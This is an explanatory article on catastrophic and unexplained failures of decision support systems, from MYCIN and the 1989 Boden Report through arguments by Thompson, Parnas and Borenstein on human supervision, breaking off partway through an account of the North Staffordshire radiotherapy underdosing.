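# Catastrophic and Unexplained Failures of Decision Support Systems, and Calls to Restrict Their Unsupervised Use

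## What is a decision support system, and when is it unsupervised?

A decision support system is a computer system that gives information, predictions or recommendations to someone making a decision. Hospitals use them to warn doctors about drug interactions, plant operators use them to diagnose faults, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence and propose targets. Some run on a few hundred hand-written rules, and others use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish three functions that a system may perform alone or in combination: describing a situation, predicting how it will develop, and recommending what to do about it.

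The best figures on how common these systems are come from medicine. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinicians have had them since the 1980s and now commonly meet them inside electronic medical records. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices at 1,614 in 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. As of September 2026, none of them ran on a large language model. The list covers products that may be sold, so it doesn't show how many hospitals use each one, and it leaves out the general-purpose chatbots that doctors consult informally. Industrial use is harder to measure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, held a public workshop in September 2026 that covered AI use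 across the nuclear sector, but this shows interest and is little evidence of actual use. For military use, Blanchard and Bruun cite reported use by Israel in Gaza and by both sides in the Russia–Ukraine war, and NATO's announcement in April 2025 that it had acquired an AI-enabled warfighting system.

By the late 1980s, expert systems, programs that store human expertise as facts and rules and draw conclusions from them, had reached medicine and industrial process control, where a bad decision can kill. In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) described growing concern about catastrophic errors and about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. Fox also noted calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical settings, citing the 1989 Boden Report by a British working party. How far the concern was justified depends on how the systems reach their conclusions and on who, if anyone,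 checks them before they take effect.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, usually in if–then form. The inference engine is a program that compares those rules with the facts of a case, adds any conclusions that follow, and repeats this until it reaches an answer or no more rules apply. Because the two parts are separate, a specialist can correct a rule without changing the engine.

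The standard example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a version with 200 rules; by 1978 there were almost 500. Under one rule, roughly, if the identity of an organism is uncertain, and it is gram-negative (a result from a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that gives the strength of the inference. MYCIN's engine worked backwards from the goal of recommending a treatment. It looked for rules that could settle that goal, then for rules that could settle the conditions of those rules, and prompted the physician for facts it needed. It ignored any rule whose conditions were false or could not be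 determined.

The program chose a drug in two steps. For each likely organism, a rule listed candidate drugs and the probability that each would work against it in the laboratory, based on figures from Stanford's microbiology service. For *Pseudomonas*, three drugs tied at 0.96, and a ranking by the project's medical experts put gentamicin ahead of the other two. The program then checked its first choice against separate rules on contraindications (reasons not to give a drug), such as the patient's age, meningitis or known allergies. If a rule excluded the drug, the program started the ranking again.

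The second step protects the patient only if the rules about exclusions are complete. An invented system, much smaller than MYCIN, shows what happens when they are not. It has three rules:

- Rule 1: if the patient has a streptococcal throat infection, then penicillin is a candidate.
- Rule 2: if the candidate is tetracycline and the patient is a young child, then exclude it.
- Rule 3: if a drug is a candidate and no rule excludes it, then recommend it.

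Now a 30-year-old arrives with a streptococcal throat infection and a history of severe allergic reactions to penicillin. Rule 1 applies, so penicillin becomes a candidate. Rule 2 does not apply, because the drug is not tetracycline and the patient is not a child. No rule has excluded the candidate, so Rule 3 applies and the system recommends penicillin, which could kill this patient. The engine applied its rules correctly, but nobody wrote a fourth rule excluding penicillin for anyone allergic to it.

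The missing rule causes harm through Rule 3, which treats "no rule excludes this drug" as if it meant "this drug is safe". The two are equivalent only if the people who wrote the rules thought of every reason to exclude a drug. The omission is also hard to notice. Apart from some standard opening questions, MYCIN requested a fact only when a rule needed it, so a system built that way, with no allergy rule, might never prompt the doctor about allergies. A printout of the rules that applied would show Rules 1 and 3, and a doctor reading quickly might well accept both. The program also could not work out the missing rule for itself. MYCIN's real rule against tetracycline for children did not include the reason, which is that their bones and teeth are still developing, so the engine had no basis for reasoning about any other drug.

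In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe defined a missing rule as a situation that requires a particular inference when no rule produces it, and tried to automate the search for such gaps. Their program checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised on cancer treatment at Stanford, by tabulating every combination of the conditions in a set of rules. In one example, three conditions with two values each gave eight combinations, two of which had no rule. The program found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, but it built its tables only from conditions that already appeared somewhere in the rule set. No rule in the penicillin example mentions allergy, so the tables would not include allergy and the program would miss the gap.

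Hospitals still run systems of this type. AHRQ PSNet's *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, a US health agency's summary of a 2018 study, describes errors that stop an alert from appearing when it should, and reports that most of the errors were found because users complained. Complaints may not reliably reveal missing alerts, since a user has to know that an alert was due to notice its absence.

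### Systems that learn from data

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. Its designers choose a mathematical form with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, and feed in many past cases with known outcomes. A training procedure then changes the weights, a little at a time, so that the outputs come closer to those outcomes. In one of the simplest versions the system computes a score,

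*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Each *x* is a fact about the patient. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

Suppose a team trains such a model to predict whether penicillin will help a patient, using records from hospitals where doctors almost never gave penicillin to people allergic to it. The records will contain hardly any cases of penicillin harming an allergic patient. With so little evidence, training may set the weight for allergy close to zero. If it does, the model will recommend penicillin to the 30-year-old, just as the three rules did.

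A careful reader could still spot the problem in a model with ten weights. A modern neural network passes its inputs through many layers and may have billions of weights, and generally no single weight represents allergy. Investigators can often learn something by changing an input and watching how the output changes, but they cannot look through the weights for a missing rule. Blanchard and Bruun warn that such systems can fail in ways that are highly unpredictable or barely perceptible to the user, and that some faults become noticeable only after significant harm. Learning does have an advantage, because training can pick up a pattern that no expert thought to write down, and the penicillin system failed because of an unwritten rule.

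The difficulty is greater with language models. A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of a text, and it composes an answer one fragment at a time. It will usually mention allergies when asked about antibiotics, because medical writing usually does, but this is a statistical tendency, and a different wording of the question may produce a different answer. The model will also give reasons on request, but those reasons are more generated text and may not match the computation behind the recommendation. MYCIN's list of applied rules, by contrast, was a record of steps the program had taken. Even so, MYCIN's rule-based explanations could not cover its ranking of drugs, which ran as ordinary program code outside the rules.

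### Four degrees of independence

How a system produces an output is separate from what happens to that output. In order of increasing power, the penicillin system might display information only, recommend a drug, act unless someone stops it, or act alone.

Official scales divide the same range differently. The NRC's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* sets out levels for nuclear plants. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which its coding panel revised in May 2026, classifies medical software for the codes that describe doctors' services. The matches below are approximate.

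| Degree | The prescribing system | NRC | AMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays information | Shows test results and risk scores | Level 1, insight | Assistive or augmentative |
| Recommends | Proposes penicillin, and a doctor must sign | Level 2, collaboration | Autonomous, Level I |
| Acts unless stopped | Sends the order after ten minutes unless a doctor cancels it | Level 3, operation | Autonomous, Levels II and III |
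| Acts alone | Starts an infusion with nobody watching | Level 4, fully autonomous | No equivalent |

An unsupervised, or autonomous, system is one whose output takes effect without a person approving it first. The systems in the bottom two rows fit this definition. A system that acts unless stopped is unsupervised even while a doctor watches it, because if an emergency calls the doctor away, it will still give the penicillin, whereas a system that only recommends will give no drug until the doctor comes back. Within the AMA's third degree, Level II software must give the physician a reasonable opportunity to cancel before anything happens, while Level III software starts the treatment and continues it unless a physician intervenes.

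Official documents define "autonomous" differently. The AMA applies the word at Level I to software whose recommendations a physician must still accept or reject, because its test is whether the software forms a clinical interpretation independently. The NRC uses it only for systems in which training on data has determined both what action to take and when. It classes a reactor protection system that trips when a reading crosses a fixed limit as automation, even though nobody approves the trip. Acting without approval is not always more dangerous, since waiting for approval in a case like this could be worse.

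Blanchard and Bruun argue that a system's configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category it falls into. Their example is the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently.

### Advisory on paper, decisive in practice

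Developers often describe their products as advisory. In a typical example, *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System*, a 2026 study of a system for managing the blood thinner warfarin, states that the health professional may accept or disregard any suggestion and remains responsible for the final decision. The clinics in the study may work that way, but the wording cannot establish it, because the right to disagree is of little use to a professional who lacks the means to exercise it.

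A reviewer who must clear 120 recommendations an hour has thirty seconds for each. If everything the reviewer knows about a case comes from the same screen as the recommendation, the reviewer has nothing to check it against. If refusing requires a written justification while accepting takes one click, most people will accept. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, also makes acceptance more likely. Blanchard and Bruun describe the human becoming a "passive approver" of what the system recommends. They add that a system that ranks possible targets affects which ones the user considers at all, so part of the decision is made before the user approves anything.

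The reviewer is still formally responsible for the result. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stressed that the people using a military system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. The possible uses it lists include decisions about whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long.

How often users overrule a system is weak evidence of whether they really review its recommendations. A low rate could mean that they approve everything without checking, or that the system is rarely wrong. The rate at which users reject wrong recommendations is a better measure.

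### Catastrophic errors and unexplained failures

A use of a system is safety-critical if failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. The term describes the use, so the same prescribing program is safety-critical on a ward but harmless in a classroom. A catastrophic error is a wrong output that leads to deaths or other severe, irreversible harm. If a pharmacist catches the penicillin order, the system's error is not catastrophic.

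Fox wanted these systems to perform well, but also wanted it to be possible to establish the reasons when a decision led to an error. A failure is unexplained if investigators could not establish the cause, or if the cause remains in dispute or unpublished. For example, if the 30-year-old died after receiving the penicillin and investigators could not establish why, the failure would be unexplained.

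The hospital may never find the cause. It may have replaced the rules the following week without keeping a copy. With a learned system, the hospital might have kept everything and be able to reproduce the fatal recommendation, but still not know why the weights produced it.

Or the hospital might find the cause only two years later, when a pharmacist investigating a series of allergic reactions notices that the system has no allergy rule. The failure is then explained, but other patients have received the same advice in the meantime.

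A failure may also go unexplained because its cause is disputed or withheld. For example, the supplier may blame the hospital for switching off an allergy check while the hospital blames the supplier, and the investigators' report stays confidential. Somebody may still know what happened, so an organisation's refusal to explain a failure is not evidence that its engineers could not explain it. Publishing the report would not help a hospital that had already thrown away its records.

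## What did the Boden Report and the debate around it call for?

The Boden Report was a 76-page book, *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, which Oxford University Press published in 1989. ("Knowledge-based system" is another name for an expert system.) The Council for Science and Society, a British charity that promoted early discussion of new technologies, organised the working party behind it, which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden chaired. The University of Edinburgh's records credit the book to nine authors, Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues (1989). Some, such as Boden and Alan Bundy of Edinburgh, worked in AI, and others were lay people. This account relies on reviews and press articles of the time, which quote only fragments of the book and do not list its thirteen recommendations.

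### What the working party wrote

The authors explained how the programs work and suggested that they do best as knowledgeable assistants to a human expert. They then surveyed finance, law, education, health and the military. In finance, they worried about programs that trade with one another. The journalist David Tebbutt's *Expert systems present a moral maze* (1989) quotes their warning that if all the programs sold at once, "the entire market would sink like a rock". Their military example was a program for managing a battle. An earlier Tebbutt column, *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* (about 1988), quotes their objection that the program is so complex, and so impossible to test realistically, that nobody can know whether it will work properly "until it is too late".

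The book discusses the benefits and dangers of AI from three points of view, which Tebbutt traced to the US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress. Believers expect AI to improve justice, education and work. Social critics accept that it may succeed technically, but expect it to strengthen those who already hold power. They also warn about people accepting a program's advice uncritically, and about autonomous military systems. Disbelievers think many of AI's goals are out of reach, partly because human knowledge is hard to write down formally.

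The book gave disbelievers little space. In *Book reviews* (1990), published in the journal that carried Fox's editorial, the industrial scientist Hawkins attributed this to the authors' evident faith in what the systems could do. Thomas, an AI researcher at Leeds who reviewed the book in the same issue, wanted to hear more from the disbelievers because their arguments might have helped identify where the systems should not be used.

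Tebbutt also paraphrased the authors' list of five ways a knowledge-based system can fail. The examples in brackets apply them to the penicillin system described earlier.

- The information in the system is wrong. (The patient's record omits an allergy.)
- The rules that process the information are unreliable. (One of them gives children an adult dose.)
- The system and the user mean different things by the same term. (The programmer counted only severe reactions as "allergy", while the nurse counts any rash.)
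- The program goes awry when it receives an input that nobody expected. (Someone types a baby's age in months, and the program reads it as years.)
- The people affected do not share the values on which the system rests. (The designers preferred the cheapest effective drug, and the patient would rather avoid side effects.)

A missing rule has no entry of its own, so the absent allergy rule could count as either an unreliable set of rules or an unexpected patient. A conflict of values differs from the rest because the program may be doing exactly what its designers intended, and debugging will not remove the complaint.

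According to Hawkins, the thirteen recommendations ranged from education and support for socially desirable uses to industry standards and codes of practice. Tebbutt reported a proposal for legislation to ensure that nobody is misled about the nature of an expert system offered to the public. Thomas mentioned a call to consider future regulation of how people build and use expert systems, chiefly those offered to the public. A bookseller described the recommendations in the Council for Science and Society's *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-based Systems* as being for "professionalism in future development and marketing".

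The book also discussed a code of conduct for people working in AI, by Blay Whitby, who had served in the Royal Air Force and worked in industry before turning to philosophy. In *Professionalism and AI* (1988), Whitby argued that pressure for such codes was coming from several directions, and that they would be largely worthless unless the people doing the practical work wrote them.

Bundy had already drafted a different code, for companies. *Raising the Standards of AI Products*, a 1985 paper by Bundy and Clutterbuck, proposed an international association of AI vendors. Each member would have to tell customers what its product could and could not do, what bugs it was known to have, what would happen if it failed, and what skill its user needed. A panel would hear complaints and could reprimand a company, order it to pay compensation or expel it. The panel would not inspect products before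 sale, because inspection was expensive and experts were scarce. It would therefore act only after someone had complained, which would be too late if a product's first serious error were fatal. Bundy and Clutterbuck acknowledged that the scheme left out government bodies such as the military.

### Did it call for restrictions?

Fox cited the Boden Report for calls to restrict "unsupervised or autonomous systems" where safety is critical. The report's authors sound less alarmed in Thomas's review, which quotes them as "pleasantly surprised" to have found few dangerous or undesirable applications. Thomas thought the book would have carried much more authority "had it been possible specifically to exclude safety critical applications".

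The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Fox and Thomas were writing about different restrictions. Thomas wanted to keep knowledge-based systems out of safety-critical work altogether, including systems that only advise. Fox's phrase covers systems that act without supervision. The working party could have rejected the wider exclusion and still wanted a person in charge of anything dangerous, and a good deal of evidence suggests that it did. Hawkins wrote that the authors "heavily underlined" the dangers of systems that take consequential action with no human authority in the loop, above all in the military, where secrecy keeps development from public scrutiny. The authors' preference for systems that assist human experts also suggests that they wanted people to stay in charge.

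Although the report underlined the danger of unsupervised systems, no reviewer reports a recommendation that would have stopped anyone deploying one. The thirteen recommendations may well include such a restriction, but it would have been the most drastic proposal in the book, and neither the three reviewers nor the journalist mentioned it. It is safer to conclude that the working party warned strongly against unsupervised systems and that most of its practical proposals concerned standards, honest marketing and education.

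The "pleasantly surprised" remark was about existing or expected applications in the late 1980s, so it has little bearing on later ones. Thomas accepted it as fair given the limited knowledge at the time, but added that asbestos and high-rise flats had also once looked harmless.

Hawkins complained that the authors had concentrated on "public" systems, in fields such as health, education and law, which everyone meets sooner or later. They had ignored the "private" systems inside companies, each affecting a small group, which Hawkins expected to outnumber the public ones by orders of magnitude. A program that advises the operators of a chemical plant is private in this sense, and its failure could kill people. But Hawkins was more concerned with competitiveness than with safety, and also faulted the authors for neglecting what would happen to British firms that failed to adopt the technology.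 Hawkins did not think the risks were unique to expert systems. In 1980 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had begged American military programmers not to use the programming language Ada for safety-critical software, arguing that it was too complex ever to verify properly.

The third reviewer, Nicholls, of Oxford's Programming Research Group, disagreed on that point and expected errors in knowledge-based systems to do more harm than errors in ordinary programs. Designers make these systems appear natural and human, which makes wrong output more plausible. The systems can have all the usual bugs, and they also inherit the expert's errors of judgement, which are subtler. Some systems could display the chain of reasoning behind an answer, a popular remedy, but Nicholls thought few users would be able to evaluate it and that seeing it would mostly strengthen their belief that the answer was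 right. Nicholls found some of the report's recommendations too tentative, vague or impractical to adopt. The sections on regulation and good practice were better, and would have calmed many of Nicholls's fears if people followed them, but Nicholls thought people in AI might ignore them in the rush to install new systems.

### Fox's requirements

In the editorial, Fox took a different approach from the working party, attributing the danger to a gap in research. AI researchers had put great effort into getting programs to draw conclusions, but too little into how a program should then choose what to do. A sound choice also depends on how serious each mistake would be, how much information is enough, and what should happen when new information arrives.

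Decision theory already had an answer to part of this. For each possible action *a*, list the outcomes *o*, give each a probability and a value, and choose the action with the highest expected value:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient with the penicillin allergy has a 5 per cent chance of a severe reaction to the drug, which we value at −1,000, and is otherwise cured, which we value at +10. Penicillin's expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. Another drug with a 90 per cent chance of a cure and no serious risk scores 9, so the calculation favours it. But like the three rules, the formula fails if nobody lists "severe reaction" as an outcome, because penicillin then scores 10 and ranks first.

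Fox's general point was that classical decision procedures are sound but inflexible when something unanticipated happens, and so "may require critical monitoring and supervision". Copying human experts would not solve the problem, because psychologists had found that people judge probabilities poorly and that even experts suffer lapses of memory and attention. But according to research by the psychologist James Shanteau that Fox cited, good experts do have a sense of what is relevant, when to make an exception, and which decisions they should not make at all.

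Fox drew two groups of requirements from this. To meet the performance requirements, a system should make good decisions even on poor data, which includes judging how reliable its sources are and looking for others. It should also work out which decision the situation calls for, and change its goals as events develop. For example, a program that keeps diagnosing a fault while the plant catches fire fails to do this, even if its diagnosis is correct.

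The requirements about responsibility are for the people who oversee the system. Fox wanted the reasons for an error to be traceable, and he wanted a skilled supervisor to be able to override the system "where it is practical and appropriate". To make both possible, the system should let people inspect its goal, the options it considered, the data it had, the assumptions it made about them, the conclusions it reached and its reasons for choosing its method. This is much more than a printout of the rules that applied. A doctor who could see the options and assumptions might notice that allergies were missing from them. Nicholls's doubt applies here too, though, because the doctor would need the time and knowledge to look.

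In the editorial, Fox did not endorse the calls for restrictions. Fox thought that even a clever combination of logical and probabilistic inference was "not by itself an adequate basis for fully autonomous decision making", and concluded that researchers needed a better theory, which Fox went on to pursue in engineering work. As Fox worded it, the condition on the override might also exempt systems that must act in milliseconds, since a person cannot practically override them.

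The editorial names no catastrophe caused by an expert system. It offers evidence only of concern, citing the Boden Report and a British television programme in which practitioners and critics argued about medical, industrial and military uses. The programme was almost certainly the BBC's *The Experts' Expert* (1990), an episode of the series *Electric Avenue*. Fox's footnote dates the series to 1989, but the BBC's archive says this episode was first broadcast on 22 January 1990. An earlier series ran from October 1988 to January 1989, but the archive lists no episode on expert systems in it. Fox took part in the later programme and so probably knew of it before it was broadcast. Fox's participation also makes the programme a weaker sign of public alarm.

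The programme lasted 23 minutes, and much of it was favourable. Baltimore County's police used an expert system to track burglars, and British doctors used one for suspected heart attacks. A later segment covered how the hundreds of rules in such a system may be inconsistent or incomplete. It featured Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at the University of California, Irvine, John Shore of the US Naval Research Laboratory, Ian Reid of the company Data Logic, and the former education minister Shirley Williams.

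The industrial example was BP's chemical complex at Grangemouth in Scotland, where an expert system advised on more efficient ways to produce butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. The programme raised the question of whether the system was advising the operators of a potentially dangerous plant or controlling the plant itself. This part, in which John Cullyer of the University of Warwick appeared, also covered how anyone could certify a knowledge-based system as safe. The BBC presented Grangemouth as a plant in normal operation and reported no accident there.

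In the programme's military section, the American general Bernard Randolph spoke about systems to help pilots cope with the amount of information in a modern jet. Jasper Lupo of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described programs that recommended tactical plans, and Britain was working on similar ones for tank battles in defence of NATO territory. The programme also described "smart" missiles that would carry a digital map and a profile of their target, and would find it without human intervention. Within a quarter of an hour, it had covered both software that advises the police and a weapon that acts alone, and the arguments for restricting one do not automatically apply to the other.

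A week later the same series broadcast *Computers Can't Go Wrong, Can They?* (1990), about safety-critical software in general. Its premise was that such software had no safety standards. It reported that the British Computer Society had called for a register of software used in life-critical systems, from which regulators could at least have learned where such software was in use.

### Thompson's argument for keeping a human in charge

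The plainest demand for a prohibition predates the Boden Report and came out of the dispute over nuclear weapons. In 1984 *The Scotsman* published *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, by Henry Thompson and the Edinburgh group of Computing and Social Responsibility, an organisation of computer professionals. It argued mainly against "launch on warning", a policy of firing nuclear missiles as soon as sensors report an enemy attack, before the enemy's missiles land. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had recently installed missiles in Europe within eight minutes' flight of their targets, and some planners believed that only a computer could assess a warning in the time left.

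The title refers to a false alarm. According to Thompson, on 5 October 1960 the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland reported to the North American air defence command that a missile attack on the United States had begun. The Canadian air marshal in command had the report checked, and after 15 to 20 minutes it proved false. The radar had picked up echoes from the moon, which was rising where the designers had expected only missiles.

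Thompson's argument runs as follows.

1. A computer system can make reliable judgements only if its designers have described, in advance, every circumstance that may affect the judgement.
2. For some tasks they cannot do this. Infrared readings and radar signals are ambiguous, their meaning depends on context, and the range of possible contexts is vast.
3. So even correct software on sound hardware will sometimes apply a rule in a situation that the rule does not fit.
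4. With ordinary systems people discover such errors in use and correct them. After a mistaken launch or a reactor meltdown there is no second chance.
5. Simulation cannot take the place of real use, because those who write the simulation work from the same incomplete description as those who wrote the system.
6. Therefore such systems must not operate without human supervision, and nobody should deploy them where effective supervision is impossible.

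The important point is that correct software can still do the wrong thing, which Thompson illustrates with a billing program. The program subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the units used, and bills for the rest. If the customer has used nothing more, it sends a bill for £0.00. Its arithmetic is right and it has followed its specification, the written statement of what it should do, but the specification did not provide for this customer. Thompson's larger example is the 1965 blackout across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. In Thompson's account, the computers that monitored and controlled the grid all worked exactly as specified, but the specification did not anticipate a particular combination of generator problems, and each inappropriate response led to another. Thompson gives no source for this account or for the description of the moonrise.

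The first three steps of Thompson's argument show only that a system of this kind is not infallible, which is not enough to justify a ban. The article treats "reliable" and "infallible" as synonyms, but a system can be very reliable without being infallible. If *p* is the chance of a mistaken launch in any one year, the chance of at least one over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance over fifty years is about 5 per cent, which is intolerable for a nuclear war. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance is about one in twenty million, which many people would accept for a reactor. Failures like the moonrise one will always recur, but the argument does not establish how often.

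People cannot foresee every situation either, so if that were enough to disqualify a decision-maker, it would also disqualify the supervisor. Thompson also needs to claim that people notice more often than these systems do when an unplanned-for situation is strange. The Thule incident supports this, since the officers doubted the warning and checked it. But it is only one incident, and the check took 15 to 20 minutes. With missiles eight minutes away, the officers would have run out of time. The incident therefore gives stronger support to the last part of the conclusion, that people should not deploy these systems where supervision cannot work, than to the idea that a supervisor makes them safe.

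Whether to prohibit something also depends on the alternative. The obvious alternative to launch on warning was to rely on weapons that could survive a first strike. Thompson declared that "we cannot have reliable automatic safety control systems for nuclear reactors", now or ever. But a reactor protection system that trips at a fixed limit can work without identifying what caused the reading, and if it trips wrongly, the plant usually loses only some production. The system can put the reactor into a safe state whenever there is doubt. An aircraft in flight has no such state because its control system cannot simply stop, a difficulty that *Electric Avenue* had covered in January 1989. A nuclear launch system does not have one in quite the same sense either, because declining to fire is safe if the warning is false but defeats the purpose of the policy if the warning is true.

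The claim about simulation is also too strong. Engineers can test a system on recordings of real radar signals, or on scenarios devised by people who had no part in the design, and either might include a moonrise that the designers forgot. But these tests cannot include a situation that no one has recorded or imagined.

A narrower argument still holds. If an error would be catastrophic and irreversible, no safe default exists, and nobody can test the system in anything like its real conditions, then nobody can know that *p* is small, even if it is. That is a good reason to refuse permission until those who want to deploy the system can show that *p* is small. This argument does not justify "not ever", and it would cover far fewer systems than a ban on all unsupervised, safety-critical systems.

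### Parnas and missile defence

The software engineer David Parnas made almost exactly this case about a real project a year after Thompson. In March 1983 President Reagan had called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", whose computers would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them. Parnas sat on the panel that advised on the computing, but he resigned on 28 June 1985 and published his reasons as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had worked for years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons research as such.

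Parnas began by explaining why software is less trustworthy than other engineering products. Continuous functions describe most physical structures, so a small change in load produces a small change in response, and an engineer who has tested a beam at two loads can be fairly sure of what happens in between. In a program, however, one altered input can trigger a different branch and produce a completely different output, and a large program has too many states for anyone to test them all. Dividing the program into small modules helps, but their interactions still cause surprises.

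Programmers usually repair software after they have seen it fail. Parnas recalled programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to make changes, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Programmers could not work this way on a missile defence system. The designers would not know how the enemy's missiles and decoys behaved until the battle, and the enemy could change them that day. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions beforehand. The battle would be over too soon for people to intervene, let alone correct the program. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

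Parnas claimed that no one could know whether the system would work, which is more careful than Thompson's claim that it must fail. Parnas's argument does not rule out that the system would have worked when needed. He objected that a government would be staking its defence on something it had no way to check.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in his July 1985 notes *Computing for SDI* that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs, that is, proving mathematically that they do what their specifications require. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks large programs are inherently impossible to get right. Parnas's doubts about proof were largely practical. The mathematical descriptions of real programs were too complicated for the programmers and computers of the time, and better tools could change that. But Thompson had already granted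 that correct software was possible, and a proof would not have helped at Thule. A program proved to match a specification that omits the moon will still report the moon as an attack.

Parnas did not expect AI to help. In *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that many of its celebrated techniques were "cut and try" methods, in which the programmer adjusts the program until it seems to work, and that these would not lead to trustworthy products. The criticism has some force for expert systems, because developers usually did improve them by running cases and adding rules when the answers looked wrong. But it does little to settle whether other methods could have done better on problems that nobody knew how to specify exactly.

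In the United States, Terry Winograd, a pioneer of AI at Stanford who had become a critic of it, helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which opposed the military use of expert systems. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports that Winograd too cited the radar echoes from the moon, and that he held that expert systems greatly magnified the potential for such errors, though it gives no figures for this. His more original worry was that the systems isolate experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions. A specialist who writes a rule will not be there when, years later, the rule is applied to a case it does not fit.

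British computer scientists were having the same argument, and Boden was part of it. Ennals, reviewing Whitby's handbook of professionalism in *Book Reviews*, recalls that Boden chaired a British Computer Society meeting in December 1985 on whether professionals should work on the Strategic Defense Initiative. Boden, who also chaired the 1989 working party, therefore knew the case against autonomous military systems well, which helps explain why the book is much sterner about them than about anything else.

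### Borenstein at NATO

Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a pacifist, was less sure than these critics that a person in the loop would make a difference. His *My life as a NATO collaborator* (1989) describes a NATO workshop he attended in Bavaria in September 1987 on how people and computers work together in military command. One of the workshop's four panels dealt with decision support systems and recommended further research. Borenstein thought these systems contained more data than a person could digest in a lifetime and were extremely hard to use, though a commander might have only minutes or seconds to consult one.

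Borenstein's own panel considered help and training software built into the command system, and some participants wanted an expert system to provide the help. Borenstein asked them to imagine an operator who is used to doing whatever the computer suggests. With only moments to respond in a battle, the operator presses the help button, and the computer recommends pressing the red one. Borenstein wrote that proposals to let computers fire missiles without a human decision had met much justified resistance, but that if people press the button whenever the computer advises it, "the loop is closed almost as effectively as if humans weren't involved".

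This undermines a simple ban on unsupervised systems, which would permit Borenstein's help program because a person must still press the button, even though the result could be the same as if the system acted alone. Thompson had allowed for this problem by requiring effective supervision, but did not explain how to tell whether supervision was effective. Borenstein offered an imagined scene and no measurements, so how often real operators would obey bad advice remained unknown.

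He also objected to training operators on the live command computer, where only a single word on the screen might distinguish an exercise from a war. A war-game tape had already set off a false nuclear alert in 1979. The panel agreed that NATO should avoid this kind of training entirely in certain contexts and always treat it as potentially very dangerous.

Borenstein got less of what he wanted on expert systems. When he pressed a civilian contractor on whether an AI help system was more likely than a conventional one to give catastrophically wrong results, the contractor replied that it probably was, "if you were interested in that sort of question". The officers did care about such questions, and they backed Borenstein when another civilian dismissed a risk as too improbable to discuss. But many of the civilians had their own AI projects and did not want the final report to condemn the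 field. The panel settled on a statement that AI was not "yet" ready for use in these systems, and recommended that NATO continue to fund AI research.

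## How have decision support systems failed in medicine and industry?

Fox's 1990 editorial named no catastrophe, but a failure of the kind it warned about had already gone unnoticed for eight years. From 1982 until late 1991, the radiotherapy department of the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in Stoke-on-Trent gave about a thousand cancer patients less radiation than their doctors had prescribed. The department planned the treatments with a computer system that was not an expert system. The later failures in Panama, Sheffield and Ohio also involved ordinary programs doing ordinary arithmetic, which supports Hawkins's view that the risks were never unique to expert systems.

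### North Staffordshire: a correction applied twice

A treatment planning system calculates how long a radiation beam must stay on to deliver the prescribed dose. The error in North Staffordshire affected only patients treated with the isocentric technique, in which, as The Independent explained, the machine rotates around the body. The tumour sits at the centre of the rotation, so the patient's skin is nearer to the source than in the standard arrangement. The beam is stronger there, so a correction factor shortens the treatment. The planning system that the department began using in 1982 already applied this factor, but staff applied it again.

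In a simplified example with invented numbers, the centre of rotation is 100 centimetres from the source and the tumour is 10 centimetres deep, so the skin is 90 centimetres from the source. The strength of the beam falls with the square of the distance, so the factor is (90/100)² = 0.81. A treatment that would take 100 seconds in the standard arrangement should take 81. Applying the factor twice cuts the time to about 66 seconds, and the patient receives 81 per cent of the prescribed dose. A patient whose tumour was 3 centimetres deep would receive 6 per cent less than the prescribed dose. The real shortfalls ranged from 5 to 30 per cent.

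The computer's figure was correct, although press reports said that it had miscalculated the doses. The printout gave a corrected treatment time, but the staff took it for an uncorrected one and corrected it again. The working party's list of failures groups this case with others in which a term has one meaning in the system and another for the user. The department had no procedure for testing a new planning system before relying on it, and such a test might have exposed the misunderstanding in the first week.

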